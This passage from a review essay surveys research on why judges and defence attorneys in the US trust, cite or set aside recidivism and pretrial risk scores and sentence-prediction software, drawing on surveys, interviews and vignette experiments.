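Virginia offers a fairer test, because its judges can see what the tool recommends. The NVRA had been part of the sentencing paperwork across the state for about 15 years when *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) reported a survey of the judges who use it. Between November 2017 and January 2018, the researchers wrote to all 161 Circuit Court judges, who handle the state's felony cases. The survey was anonymous and came with a cover letter from the chief justice, and 85 judges (53 percent) replied. *Judicial Appraisals of Risk Assessment in Sentencing* (Monahan, Metz and Garrett, 2018) describes the same survey, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

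Eight in ten of the judges believed that a sentence for a drug or property crime should reflect the risk of new crimes as well as the seriousness of the old one. Eight in ten were familiar with the tool. About half always or almost always considered its result, and another third usually did. One judge, who was in the minority, paid very little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." When judging risk, about half gave the tool and their own experience equal weight, while a third relied mainly on experience.

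Unlike the judges in Pennsylvania, these judges knew about the tool and mostly accepted the idea behind it, but many lacked somewhere to send people other than prison. Seven in ten rated the local alternatives, such as drug treatment and mental health programmes, as "less than adequate", and another 5 percent called them "virtually non-existent". Three-quarters said that more alternatives would change how they sentenced. In one judge's area, a person referred to the local mental health service waited 13 weeks for a first interview.

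A judge can believe the NVRA's prediction and still reject its recommendation because the county has no treatment programme to offer. Counting such rejections as overrides makes a shortage of treatment look like distrust of the score.

Garrett and Monahan also found that judges in districts with more treatment services gave more alternative sentences without jail. This fits what the judges said about budgets, although blaming the budget is also convenient for them. An older survey that Garrett and Monahan cite, of juvenile court judges and probation officers in four states, supports the same explanation. Half of the respondents frequently overrode the tools' recommendations, and judges were particularly likely to do so where community and residential placements were scarce.

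The Virginia judges were less open to being required to explain their decisions. In the survey, two-thirds opposed a rule that would make judges write down a reason for refusing an alternative sentence to someone with a low score, although six in ten expected it to increase the use of alternatives. If the same judges answered both questions, at least a quarter of them opposed a rule that they expected to work. Their written comments were mostly about time, and one judge estimated that the explanation would add three to ten minutes to each sentencing.

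In 2013 Kentucky's supreme court told judges to give written reasons if they imposed cash bail on low- or moderate-risk defendants before trial. Some judges wrote only "flight risk" or "danger", so the rule may have achieved less than expected.

Virginia's training was thin too. New judges got two slides on the NVRA, in a presentation of 26, and no more after that.

### What the number leaves out

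Judges who decide on pretrial release have less time and information than sentencing judges, so they ought to welcome a score more, and to some extent they do. DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, in *The Intuitive-Override Model*, a 2021 article in the federal courts' journal *Federal Probation*, interviewed judges in three cities that adopted the PSA early. The cities were on the East Coast, in the Midwest and on the West Coast, with populations from about 250,000 to a million. Every judge saw at least some value in the tool. Those who liked it best said it quickly brought together what they would have looked for anyway, such as missed hearings, violent charges and recent convictions.

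Even these judges tended to treat the PSA as confirmation of a decision they had already reached. Like the Pennsylvania judges, they recommended their tool for younger and less confident colleagues. Risk scores are unlikely to change many decisions if judges think they are useful mainly for other judges.

The sceptical judges talked mostly about facts the PSA leaves out. One listed addiction, stable housing and ties to the community. Judges in places that had previously used a different tool were accustomed to treating such facts as signs of risk, and dropping them felt wrong. Several said that in domestic violence cases they wanted the police report, the victim's statement and an assessment of how likely the violence was to turn lethal. One judge found it "hard to wrap your head around" releasing an accused burglar based on data from other cases.

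Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, heard similar complaints in four large urban courts in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West. Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges then hearing pretrial cases there and watched 50 hours of hearings in the Midwestern court. The courts used different tools, but all the tools relied heavily on criminal records.

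A judge whom Esthappan calls Garcia thought scores were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. She ignored a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score came from a long criminal history. She also thought scores were too low for people caught with extended magazines, which let a gun fire more rounds without reloading. Months later, Esthappan saw her cut off a public defender who was arguing for release based on a low score. She ordered the defendant detained because he had been caught with an extended magazine.

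Judges who complain that a score ignores the individual may mean that the prediction would be more accurate with more facts in it, which is a statistical claim and could be wrong. They may instead mean that nobody should lose their liberty because of how a group of similar people behaved, however accurate the prediction. No amount of information about the score would answer this second objection.

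Some judges don't know what a score means, and context does address that simpler problem. One of the PSA judges believed that judges are right about 50 percent of the time, the tool about 60 percent, and the two together 80 percent. The interviews give no source for those figures, and it isn't clear what "right" means when a tool gives odds. Another judge asked for a more sensible figure, the share of people with a given score who come back to court, which Montana's release grid prints. Other judges wanted regular training and results from local cases. DeMichele and colleagues concluded that the judges' limited understanding didn't come from a lack of trust.

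Explanations take time to read, however. One judge in Esthappan's study, Brown, said he looks for the reasons behind a high score to decide whether he agrees. He also said that when he comes into court in a hurry, he opens the file and goes straight to the number. Court staff and lawyers in the four courts most often said a hearing lasts five minutes.

### Discretion and blame

Sociologists have also explained resistance by arguing that professionals see the tools as a threat to their own position. *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2020) draws on fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. In both places, supporters promoted algorithms as more objective and efficient than human judgment, while the people expected to use them feared deskilling (losing the part of the job that takes expertise) and closer monitoring by managers.

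They resisted through foot-dragging and data obfuscation, which means obscuring the records so that the system can't produce anything useful. Brayne and Christin argue that in these conditions discretion moves to parts of the organisation where it is harder to see. Christin told Stanford News (2017) that many judges and prosecutors didn't use the tools, and that doubts about them arose partly because for-profit companies had made some of them.

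Pruss looked for the same fears in Pennsylvania and found only some of them. The fear of surveillance didn't apply, because nobody was using the tool to monitor judges. Nine of her 15 judges volunteered that judges hate being told what to do, though all nine said they were exceptions. She also found some support for the idea that discretion moves away from judges. Probation officers had wide freedom in preparing pre-sentence reports, and in one county they also recommended the sentence.

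The judges in Esthappan's study worried more about newspapers and voters than about managers. In two of the four counties they had to stand for re-election. One judge described releasing someone who then hurts a person as "your worst nightmare". Such a case may be on the news that evening, but nobody ever finds out that a detained person would have caused no trouble.

Judges can use a score to defend their decisions. A judge called Hall admitted justifying a decision that a victim opposed by explaining that the score pointed towards release. In most of the hearings that Esthappan watched, the judge began by announcing that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the day's decisions. When a score was inconvenient, judges used the stock phrase "despite the" score and briefly explained why they were departing from it.

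Esthappan concludes that judges cite scores selectively, and mainly to justify harsh decisions. The interviews and hearings support the claim of selective use well, but the evidence that judges mainly use scores to justify harshness is weaker. Hall used the score to defend a release, and Garcia overrode scores sometimes to detain people and sometimes to avoid detaining them. Esthappan acknowledges that interviews can't measure how judges' use of scores affects who is released.

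One finding from the four courts supports Pruss's emphasis on organisation. In the Southern county, judges mostly didn't know the pretrial officers who prepared the scores, and they were more sceptical of the scores than judges elsewhere. A judge's trust in a score plausibly depends partly on trust in the officer who prepared it, but the courts differed in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive.

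### Can a score remove bias?

In January 2020 the National Judicial College, which trains judges in Reno, Nevada, emailed its contacts a one-question survey asking whether they felt that artificial intelligence held promise to remove bias from bail and sentencing decisions. Of the 381 judges who answered, 64 percent said no, and 168 added comments. In *Content Analysis of Judges' Sentiments Toward Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment Tools*, Fine, Le and Miller (2023) split these comments into 325 statements and classed 229 as negative, 63 as positive and 33 as neutral.

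The most common theme, in 84 statements, was that a decision needs human qualities that a machine lacks. Another 73 were about the quality of the data and the programming, and 61 were defences of judicial discretion. Judges claimed in only 26 statements that AI would make bias worse, and suggested in 18 that it could help, sometimes because they recognised that they might be biased themselves.

These responses are weaker evidence about risk scores than they look. A judge could answer "no" because they think the tools are biased, that nothing can remove bias, or that there was little bias to remove. A judge might also be willing to use a tool that doesn't fully remove bias. Thirty statements expressed a fear of being replaced, but the tools are advisory. Judges with strong opinions were also probably more likely to reply to the email.

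The headline number may have changed meaning as it was repeated. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) cites a National Judicial College survey from the same period, in which 65 percent of 369 judges supposedly found AI a useful tool against bias, as long as it never replaced a judge's discretion. The two sets of figures are suspiciously close. If they come from the same poll, somebody has reported a majority of sceptics as a majority of supporters.

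Judges who had used the PSA were less worried about bias than those who answered the poll. Most thought the tool would either reduce racial disparities or leave them unchanged, since it doesn't use race and is calculated without anyone seeing the defendant. One judge said courts used to ask about jobs and ties to the community, which had kept poor and homeless people in jail. Others said a criminal record isn't neutral either, because the police stop and search men of colour more often.

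These judges agreed on many of the facts but disagreed about what to compare the scores with. A points table looks fair next to a decision based on a defendant's appearance and home address, but not next to the decision of a judge who knows how the local police behave and discounts an old drug conviction accordingly. Some complaints also apply only to certain tools. In Esthappan's study, a judge called Williams objected to counting unemployment or an unfinished education, as the tools in three of the four courts did, but the PSA counts neither.

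### Which reasons recur

The judges' reasons for setting a score aside fall into six kinds. The table gives examples of each, separately for sentencing and pretrial release.

| Kind of reason | At sentencing | Before trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unhelpful | Pennsylvania judges had no wish to change when they order reports | Middling scores add little; the PSA omits facts that judges want |
| Unexplained | "Show me the math"; two training slides in Virginia | Requests for local results and regular training |
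| Inaccurate | Belief that an experienced judge does better | Scores too high for old records, too low for dangerous weapons |
| Unfair | Worries about race and about points for youth | Some tools count unemployment; convictions reflect policing |
| Threat to discretion | "A judge, not a robot" | Insistence that the PSA is "just a tool" |
| No alternative available | Most Virginia judges short of treatment programmes | No mental health clinic, and nowhere for homeless people to go |

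Judges express confidence in their own experience in almost all of these studies. Garrett and Monahan also describe an earlier survey by Steven Chanenson and Jordan Hyatt of 137 judges in 37 states, many of whom thought their own judgment was more accurate than a tool's. Chanenson and Hyatt admitted that their sample was small and unrepresentative, but the result is consistent with the other studies. The belief is hard to change because judges rarely get the feedback that would test it. They hear about some of the people they release who go on to commit crimes, but they can't learn what the people they locked up would have done.

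Judges just as commonly want facts about the individual. Lack of explanation also comes up in most of the studies, but judges seldom gave it as their main reason. The shortage of alternatives is most prominent in Virginia, where the survey asked about it directly, so it may be missing from other studies only because nobody asked.

Better explanations alone may not get judges to use the scores. Score context would address the complaint that the scores are unexplained and part of the complaint that they are inaccurate. It would not add drug treatment places in rural Virginia, and it might make some judges more sceptical if they learned that most people with a high score are never arrested for violence.

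### Stated trust and actual use

These findings rely on judges describing their own behaviour, which people often do inaccurately. Judges may underreport how much a score sways them because they see themselves as independent. They may also exaggerate their use of a tool that state policy favours. In a 2019 national survey by Matthew DeMichele and colleagues, summarised by Esthappan, 63 percent of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial scores, yet 79 percent said their decisions were always or often consistent with the tool's recommendations. A judge who would have released most of the same people anyway could truthfully report that consistency even if the tool had changed nothing.

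Kennedy and colleagues more directly compared what people say with what they do. In late 2022 they recruited 1,019 people with experience in law enforcement or legal work. Participants read short profiles of real defendants from Broward County and estimated how likely each defendant was to commit another felony within two years. They then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. The researchers varied only whether they attributed the second estimate to an algorithm, an experienced judge, or a survey of people like the participant.

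Most participants stuck fairly close to their first answer, but they gave the algorithm's advice about 6 percent more weight than the judge's, and the judge's about 12 percent more than the survey's. Many of the same people were wary of algorithms in their written comments. One participant who wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" changed every estimate to match the algorithm's, while another who wrote that "Algorithms are good" ignored the advice completely.

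When asked how long a sentence should be, participants instead relied most on advice from prosecutors or an experienced probation officer, and about equally on advice from an algorithm and a judge. This suggests that people may accept a statistical forecast but still want a person to recommend the punishment.

The experiment shows that a statement such as "I don't trust algorithms" is a poor guide to what the speaker will do with one. It doesn't show that judges secretly follow scores, because only about 3 percent of the participants were judges, too few to analyse separately, and nobody's liberty depended on their answers. Relying on what judges say is less of a problem for Pennsylvania, where the state's records back up their statements.

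Newer surveys offer little evidence of what judges think of risk scores. In December 2025 researchers sent a survey to 502 randomly chosen federal judges and got 112 replies, according to Northwestern University's *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools* (2026). LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) reports that more than 60 percent of respondents had used generative AI in their work, but fewer than one in four used it daily or weekly. The questions concerned legal research software and chatbots such as ChatGPT, not risk scores, and the sample included 92 bankruptcy judges, who don't sentence defendants.

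Lowder, Thai and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of risk assessments in pretrial decision-making*, found that there was still relatively little research on why judges don't regularly follow pretrial tools. They examined features of the hearing other than the judge, including whether the defendant had a lawyer there.

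## What defence attorneys say and do

A defence attorney who distrusts a risk score can't set it aside as easily as a judge can, because the judge and the prosecutor may be reading the same score. The attorney also represents only the defendant, while the judge has to consider the public as well. So an attorney will usually want to quote a low score and attack a high one, whatever they think of the tool.

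Public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, have very little time to do either. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that some in Utah have had as many as 525 misdemeanour cases each, and some in Louisiana as many as 1,000 clients. If those are yearly figures, a full-time attorney has about four hours for each case in Utah and two for each client in Louisiana. In New Mexico, a court held the chief public defender in contempt after the overloaded office failed to appear in five cases.

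Attorneys spend few of those hours on trials. According to Law360's *Algorithms Have Potential To Reduce Sentencing Disparities*, more than 90 percent of cases settle by plea, so sentencing is often an attorney's only chance to argue for the client. That is also when the judge receives any risk score in the pre-sentence report.

The score may help a defendant. Garrett and Monahan found that 46 percent of the people in Virginia who qualified for the NVRA in 2016 scored as low risk, which made them eligible for an alternative to prison.

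The assessment may also do harm before it is scored. In *Risk and Needs Assessments*, the National Legal Aid & Defender Association tells public defenders that a client's statements in the assessment interview can count against the client. The danger is greatest when the client answers truthfully. A client who admits to daily drug use may get a treatment place or a longer sentence, and the attorney has to advise on the interview without knowing which is more likely.

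### Two sides of the same courtroom in Virginia

Most research on sentencing scores has focused on judges. In *Risk assessment in sentencing and plea bargaining*, Monahan, Metz and colleagues (2019) argued that this overlooks attorneys' arguments, which may affect judges' decisions. Their survey of 70 prosecutors and defence attorneys found a statistically significant difference in how the two groups viewed the role of reoffending risk, both at sentencing hearings and in plea bargaining. To find out why, Metz, Monahan and colleagues (2020) conducted 30 follow-up interviews with Virginia attorneys, reported in *Valid or voodoo?*

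Two interview themes in the American Judges Association's *What Do Attorneys Think About Risk Assessment Tools?* help explain why prosecutors and defence attorneys differ on these tools. Prosecutors regarded the general public as their client, while defence attorneys named the particular defendant. A forecast of a new crime matters to a prosecutor who thinks this way because the crime would harm the client. It matters to a defence attorney mostly because of what the court might do with it. Prosecutors were also more likely to believe that past behaviour strongly predicts future behaviour.

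Prosecutors and defence attorneys were equally likely to think the NVRA no more valid than their own professional intuition. The published version of *Valid or voodoo?* describes both sides' scepticism as frank.

Defence attorneys and prosecutors both doubt the tool, which is surprising because it can only recommend alternatives to prison and so ought to suit the defence more than the prosecution. Thirty interviews can't establish that the two groups doubt it to the same degree, and a defence attorney might reasonably fear that a "higher risk" result makes a judge less willing to consider treatment. Still, it is hard to explain the defence's doubts by its role in court when prosecutors share them.

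The attorneys' faith in their own intuition may be misplaced. The state's reconviction figures show that the NVRA separates people by risk to some extent, and the interviews didn't test whether attorneys could do as well. *Prediction Errors, Incarceration, and Violent Crime* (Harrington, Murdock and Shaffer, 2026) describes a related test of prosecutors. The researchers asked prosecutors how rates of violent rearrest vary with age and criminal record, then linked the answers to the cases each prosecutor had been assigned roughly at random. The prosecutors underestimated how far rearrest falls with age and overestimated how far it rises with a longer record. Their beliefs predicted whom they helped to lock up. Prosecutors with more accurate beliefs had less incarceration and less violent rearrest in their cases.

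On this evidence, defence attorneys may be right that prosecutors read too much into a criminal record. But the prosecutors also underestimated the importance of age, which is one of the NVRA's factors for larceny. An attorney with an older client would probably do better with the NVRA's table than with a prosecutor's intuition.

Pretrial tools also attract doubts about the factors they use. *Perceptions of Pretrial Risk Assessment* (2020), published in *Criminal Justice and Behavior*, compared the views of pretrial officers, judges, prosecutors and defence attorneys. Their opinions of the tools' value were related to face validity, meaning whether a factor looks as though it should predict the outcome, and to the reliability of information that defendants give about themselves. Neither measures the accuracy of the tool's predictions, and how relevant a factor looks doesn't determine how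 well it predicts. The PSA avoids relying on defendants' accounts by using only administrative records, but this means that a steady job can't improve a defendant's score.

### The defence bar's objections

The fullest published statement of the defence case is the 2018 article in The Champion on pretrial release. In it, two ACLU lawyers argue that the tools over-predict risk by design, because the data are old and come only from people whom judges released, and because flight and violence are rare.

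The point about old data is sound for any court that has since begun sending reminders. The second reason is weaker. If judges are even slightly good at spotting danger that the records don't show, the people they detained would have failed more often than released people with the same score, so the tool would understate the risk for people like them. Where people stayed in jail because they couldn't afford money bail, the error could be in either direction. Because violence is rare, a flag on its own is misleading, but a report that printed the true percentage beside it would not overstate the risk.

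The legal objections would apply even to a well-calibrated tool. The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive bail, and lawyers generally read the Supreme Court's 1951 decision in *Stack v. Boyle* as guaranteeing an individual decision to anyone entitled to bail. The article argues that a defendant may therefore present evidence against a recommendation that is based on how a group behaved. In *Salerno* (1987), the Court called liberty before trial the norm and detention the "carefully limited exception". On the article's reading, the state must show that no condition of release would be enough, and a high score can't show that, because it forecasts what happens without conditions.

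The two lawyers then apply the same principle to the dispute over COMPAS. They argue that if under the law it is better to release some people who fail than to jail people who would have done nothing wrong, the false positive rate should matter more than it does to tool designers, who prefer that a score mean the same for every race. This is a good argument about detention before trial, when the defendant is still presumed innocent, but it is much weaker at sentencing, after a conviction.

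### Software built for the defence

These objections all concern tools that can be used against a client. In a field experiment, researchers offered public defenders a tool for their own use that predicted sentences, not reoffending.

Around the start of 2016 David Abrams, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, e-mailed the head of a public defender's office to propose a trial of a tool he had built with Megan Stevenson. The tool estimated the likely range of outcomes from facts such as the offence and the client's record. They hoped it would help attorneys, particularly inexperienced ones, decide when to accept a plea offer and when to push for a better one. They would choose at random which defenders got the tool first and which of them showed its estimates to clients. The idea met resistance early.

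*Would You Be A Tool To Validate A Tool?* (2016), a post on the criminal defence blog Simple Justice, attacked the e-mail on ethical grounds: "The poor are not fodder for empirical experiments." The blogger, a defence lawyer, argued that no attorney could expose a client to an untested tool, however useful it might turn out to be. Some lawyers disagreed in the comments. One compared the plan to a clinical trial and thought it acceptable if the client gave informed consent. The blogger replied that informed consent was impossible because the attorney couldn't advise on a tool whose validity nobody knew. Another reader responded to Abrams's remark that the tool might convince a sceptical client that a deal was good by asking whether selling the plea wasn't the prosecutor's job.

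The validity problem is easier to solve than the blogger allowed, because researchers can test forecasts against sentences already handed down without involving any client. The reader's question about selling pleas is harder, because a forecast that persuades a client to give up a trial helps the client only if the forecast is right and the client had no better option.

The research went ahead, and a student on Abrams's team described what appears to be the same project for the University of Pennsylvania. In a year-long pilot at the Las Vegas public defender's office, a machine-learning model used similar past felony cases to predict the chance of incarceration and the length of the sentence. The predictions also took into account the offence, the defendant's criminal history and age, and the judge. Attorneys saw the predictions on a password-protected website. The researchers chose at random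 which attorneys and cases would have them, so they could attribute any later difference in sentences between the groups to the tool.

Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) report in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* that the defenders used the software so little that its effect on sentencing could not be measured. As a hypothetical example, suppose the tool shortens sentences by 10 percent whenever an attorney consults it, but attorneys consult it in only one case in twenty. The average sentence in the group with access would then fall by half a percent, which is too small to detect among the ordinary differences between cases.

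The defenders had expressed strong interest beforehand, and the algorithm forecast sentences more accurately than they did on a prediction quiz. The quiz measured only forecasting, though. The experiment was supposed to find out whether better forecasts lead to better deals, but too few attorneys used the tool to answer that question.

Abrams and colleagues drew three explanations from the quiz, the usage data and extensive interviews. The first is that attorneys expect a lot from new technology before they will use it, partly from habit and partly because they doubt it will be worth the trouble. That caution is reasonable, since they have only a few hours for each client. Forecasts have to change their advice often enough to justify the time spent looking them up, and an attorney who already knows what a local judge gives for a second burglary may not expect to learn much.

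Some attorneys also distrusted an algorithm that lacked facts they had, even where its predictions beat their intuition. They inferred that knowing more about a case let them predict better, but the quiz suggests that this doesn't follow. It is probably more sensible for attorneys to open the website, start from the model's figure and adjust it for an important missing fact, such as a victim who asks the judge for leniency.

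The last explanation is that designing an algorithm raises ethical questions, which can reduce trust in it. One hard question is whether to include race. If a county's judges have given Black defendants longer sentences for the same conduct, a model trained on their decisions will forecast longer sentences for Black clients, based on race itself or on facts correlated with it. The forecast may be accurate, and an attorney who relies on it may advise a Black client to accept an offer that a white client would refuse. If the designers remove race, the forecast may be too optimistic, and the client may reject the best available offer.

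The Law360 article proposes the opposite use of such a forecast, in which an attorney would tell the judge that the defendant's demographics raise the risk of a disproportionately long sentence. That seems the better use, since it makes past injustice an argument for the client, although the attorney would have to reach the judge before the plea fixed the sentence. Building the tool still involves choices that statistics can't settle. In an account published by the ACLU of Florida, people who built models to help public defenders say they had to decide what counted as an excessively long sentence, and how probable one had to be before they called a person especially likely to get it. They call these policy choices and advise caution about any such tool, presumably including their own.

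### What carries over to recidivism scores

Attorneys' distrust of a model that lacks facts probably carries over best to recidivism scores. It closely matches what judges say about those scores, and attorneys know even more than judges do about the client's family, work and state of mind. An attorney who rejects a model's forecast of the judge's behaviour because the model lacks facts about the client is unlikely to accept such a model's forecast of the client's behaviour.

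Abrams and colleagues compared how accurately attorneys and an algorithm predicted sentences, and their result does not carry over to predictions of reoffending. Guidelines and local custom make sentences fairly regular, while reoffending is harder to forecast. Few attorneys get the chance to learn from their errors about reoffending, because they often lose touch with clients once a case closes. Both attorneys and the algorithm might predict reoffending less accurately than sentences, but the quiz did not measure how much less.

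Ignoring a recidivism score out of habit or lack of time could also do more damage than ignoring the sentence software did in the experiment, where the worst result was a missed opportunity. The software was private and optional, so an attorney who ignored it relied on their own judgment. A recidivism score goes to the judge whether the defence wants it or not, and an attorney who ignores it leaves the prosecutor free to explain it.

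### Quoting and attacking the score

*Arguing The Algorithm* (2020), an article in the *Cardozo Journal of Conflict Resolution*, makes the case for defence attorneys getting involved with pretrial tools. It argues that they are well placed to challenge the data science behind the scores and to use a tool's introduction to renegotiate "going rates", the unwritten defaults that settle most cases in a courthouse, such as the usual offer for a first shoplifting. It also cites reforms in New York and New Jersey as evidence that defenders can influence policy.

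If someone with no record pleads guilty to a misdemeanour, the PSA's points table adds a point to each of their three totals at any later arrest. A client offered a quick plea and a small fine may not expect this. An attorney who knows the table can explain it, and can argue that a diversion programme without a conviction should be the standard offer for a first offence.

A favourable score doesn't always persuade a judge. *Arguing the Algorithm* cites Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's finding that the median judge in Kentucky released only 37 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The Champion article, citing a 2015 report from Santa Cruz County in California, says that judges are much more likely to override a recommendation to release than one to detain. Attorneys do cite low scores in court, as did the public defender whom a judge cut off at a hearing Esthappan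 watched.

The Champion article recommends that attorneys press judges to follow a tool's recommendation for release and attack the tool when it points to detention or strict conditions. The article also offers a principle that makes these positions consistent, though they look opportunistic, particularly when the same public defender appears before the same judge all morning. Under that principle, a low score should be enough for release without a hearing, and a high score should only allow the state to ask for a detention hearing. At that hearing, the prosecutor would need specific facts beyond the charge and anything else the tool had already counted. An attorney can take this position for every client because the law puts the burden on the state.

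An attorney following this advice for Daniel, the invented defendant charged with punching a man outside a bar, would quote Montana's 70 percent success rate, which sounds quite different from "4 out of 6", and would stop the prosecutor from counting the missed hearing twice. The attorney would also check the records for mistakes because, according to the article, they may not reflect a dismissal or an expungement (a court order that clears a conviction from someone's record).

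An attorney with four hours for a case could manage most of this, but attacking the data science takes statistical training and the tool's validation studies. It makes more sense for one person in an office to write that challenge once and for colleagues to reuse it. New Jersey's public defenders have an AI search tool that could help with the sharing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Public Defense Should Incorporate AI Carefully* describes the tool, which was built with the office, runs on the state's own computers, and lets staff put legal questions to the office's accumulated work.

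### Accuracy or role

The New Jersey tool is also a useful comparison for the sentence predictor because it retrieves colleagues' work and leaves the judgment to the attorney. Public defenders made a similar distinction when Cheong and colleagues interviewed 13 current or former defenders and one investigator between March and August 2025. The interviewees saw the most promise in AI that could transcribe and summarise large amounts of digital evidence. They thought it least suited to courtroom representation and defence strategy, because both depend on context and the client's trust.

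Ten of the 14 had never used AI professionally. Their reasons were cost, office rules, poor results and, above all, the danger to clients' confidential information. One wanted a "closed universe", a system that kept everything in-house. Only one of the four reasons, poor results, concerns accuracy. The group was not typical, since five came from a single federal office and six were law professors running or teaching in clinics. They were also talking mainly about chatbots and transcription software.

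Distrust of recidivism scores seems to be a similar mixture of doubts about accuracy and concerns that come from the defence role. Prosecutors in Virginia also believed that a tool predicts no better than an experienced lawyer, so the defence role can't be the main cause of that belief. Attorneys could change their minds about it if their office tested them, as Abrams and colleagues did, and showed them the results. The fear that a client's interview answers will do damage comes from the role, as does the objection to detaining a person because of a group's record. Evidence that the score is accurate would not answer either concern.

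Evidence that a tool is well tested would hurt a client with a high score, because the attorney would have less to attack in the tool and would mainly have to argue that the court should not act on its prediction.

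## Experiments on how a score is presented

Experiments can show what a judge would have done without a score, which interviews and surveys can't. In the experiments so far, a score shown without context has sometimes changed judges' decisions, and nobody has shown that adding context changes that effect. Adding detail, explanations or warnings has at most shifted people's estimates of risk. However, few of these studies used judges, and those that did were small or covered a single case.

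Most of the experiments use vignettes, which are short written cases. Researchers write several versions that differ in one or two details, such as whether the case includes a score, and assign participants to them at random. If the groups answer differently, the cause is either the changed details or chance.

### A label with no explanation

The closest test of how a bare score affects judges comes from juvenile court. In *What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments*, Jonnson and Viljoen (2020) asked judges, nearly all of them American, what they would do with Steve, an invented teenager who had pleaded guilty to theft. Some judges read that Steve had a history of violence, skipped school and might belong to a gang. Others read that he was committed to school, had a steady job and regretted the theft. For some judges in each group, the case added that an "empirically supported" tool had given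 him a matching rating of high or low risk, without a percentage, the factors behind the rating or an error rate.

The table shows what the 139 judges who passed the attention checks recommended.

| Steve's description | Recommendation | No rating | With rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many risk factors | Group home or secure custody | 49% | 56% |
| Many risk factors | Intensive programme | 79% | 96% |
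| Few risk factors | Group home or secure custody | 3% | 0% |
| Few risk factors | Intensive programme | 16% | 12% |

The label did not significantly change where judges would send Steve or make them think worse of him, for example by expecting him to be a lifelong criminal. When he had many risk factors, the "high" rating led more judges to recommend an intensive programme, and they agreed with one another more. This result is uncertain because only 28 judges read the high-risk version with the rating, and the test of whether the rating affected the two versions of Steve differently fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

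The design also left the label little room to change decisions. The label always agreed with the description, so judges could work out Steve's risk for themselves, and almost none of them would have locked up the low-risk version anyway. A score is more useful to a judge when it contradicts the impression the file gives, and the experiment did not include such a case.

### The same information about a poor man and an affluent one

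Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, found a much larger effect in adult sentencing. They asked 340 judges with sentencing experience to choose probation, jail or prison for a man convicted of a drug offence, in a case written so that any of the three was possible. In some versions he was a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school, and in others a computer technician with a degree. Some judges also received risk information, which was the same for both backgrounds and put him at moderate to high risk.

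The table shows how likely judges were to choose jail or prison, using figures from Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*.

| Defendant | No risk information | With risk information | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor | 45.8% | 61.2% | up 15.4 points |
| Affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% | down 15.1 points |

Judges were more lenient with the labourer when they did not see the risk information, and more lenient with the technician when they did. These changes almost exactly cancelled out, so the average chance of incarceration was about 53 percent either way. If the researchers had not varied the man's circumstances, they could easily have concluded that risk information has no effect.

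If the judges were split evenly, about 85 read each version. With groups of that size, either 15-point change alone is close to what chance could produce. But the gap between the two men reversed, swinging by about 30 points, which is much harder to explain by chance.

Skeem and her colleagues explain the result by how judges think about poverty. A judge thinking about blame may see it as a hardship that partly excuses the crime, while a judge thinking about future crime may see it as a reason to expect more. In their account, the risk information shifted judges' thinking from blame to future crime. That fits the numbers, including the otherwise odd finding that a moderate-to-high score helped the technician. But it is an interpretation of four percentages, and judges may instead have taken the same score to mean a higher risk for the labourer.

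Either way, case context determined whether the score helped or hurt the defendant. The judges had facts about the individual, which seem a natural remedy for many judges' complaint that scores ignore the individual. The experiment did not test whether score context, such as a rearrest rate, would have reduced the difference.

The researchers chose the kind of case that gives a judge the most freedom, and warn that the effect may be smaller in court or for other crimes and risk levels.

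### Six offenders in Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania's sentencing commission tested ways of presenting a score years before it removed the score from judges' forms. In 2013 researchers emailed 1,000 people who worked in the criminal courts of Allegheny, Blair, Philadelphia and Westmoreland counties. Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues analysed the 200 usable replies in *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania* (2016). The replies came from 73 probation officers, 57 prosecutors, 30 public defenders, 24 judges and 16 others.

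Each participant read one-page summaries of six real offenders and estimated how likely each was to be arrested again within three years. They then saw each offender's score on a draft of the state's tool, in one of three formats. The first gave only the total, the second added the factors on which the offender had scored points, and the third listed all eight factors with the points available and received. All participants also saw a table or bar graph of the rearrest rate at every possible score, with the rate for the offender's score highlighted. They then estimated the risk again and chose a sentence.

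| Offender | Rearrest rate at that score | Average estimate before | Average estimate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burglary 1 | 69% | 72.0% | 73.5% |
| Burglary 2 | 47% | 63.7% | 61.2% |
| Theft 1 | 26% | 34.9% | 31.4% |
| Theft 2 | 69% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| Drug delivery 1 | 33% | 47.6% | 44.6% |
| Drug delivery 2 | 26% | 63.7% | 50.1% |

After seeing the score, people changed their estimate in 45 percent of cases, and the average estimate for an offender moved by about four points. Before seeing it, they had overestimated the risk for all six offenders, compared with the rate for people with the same score. The average gap fell from about 15 points to about 11. In the second drug case, their average estimate was still 50 percent even though they had just seen a highlighted figure of 26 percent.

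Some of that resistance may be reasonable. The summaries covered each person's education, work, mental health and drug use, which the tool did not use, so a reader might have had grounds to think an offender riskier than others with the same score. The psychologist Paul Meehl called this the "broken leg" problem, because a formula that predicts someone's habits well will fail on the day they break a leg. But people who find such exceptions in most cases are probably overconfident. Ruback and colleagues add that the summaries already contained the facts behind the score, so the score may have seemed to offer nothing new.

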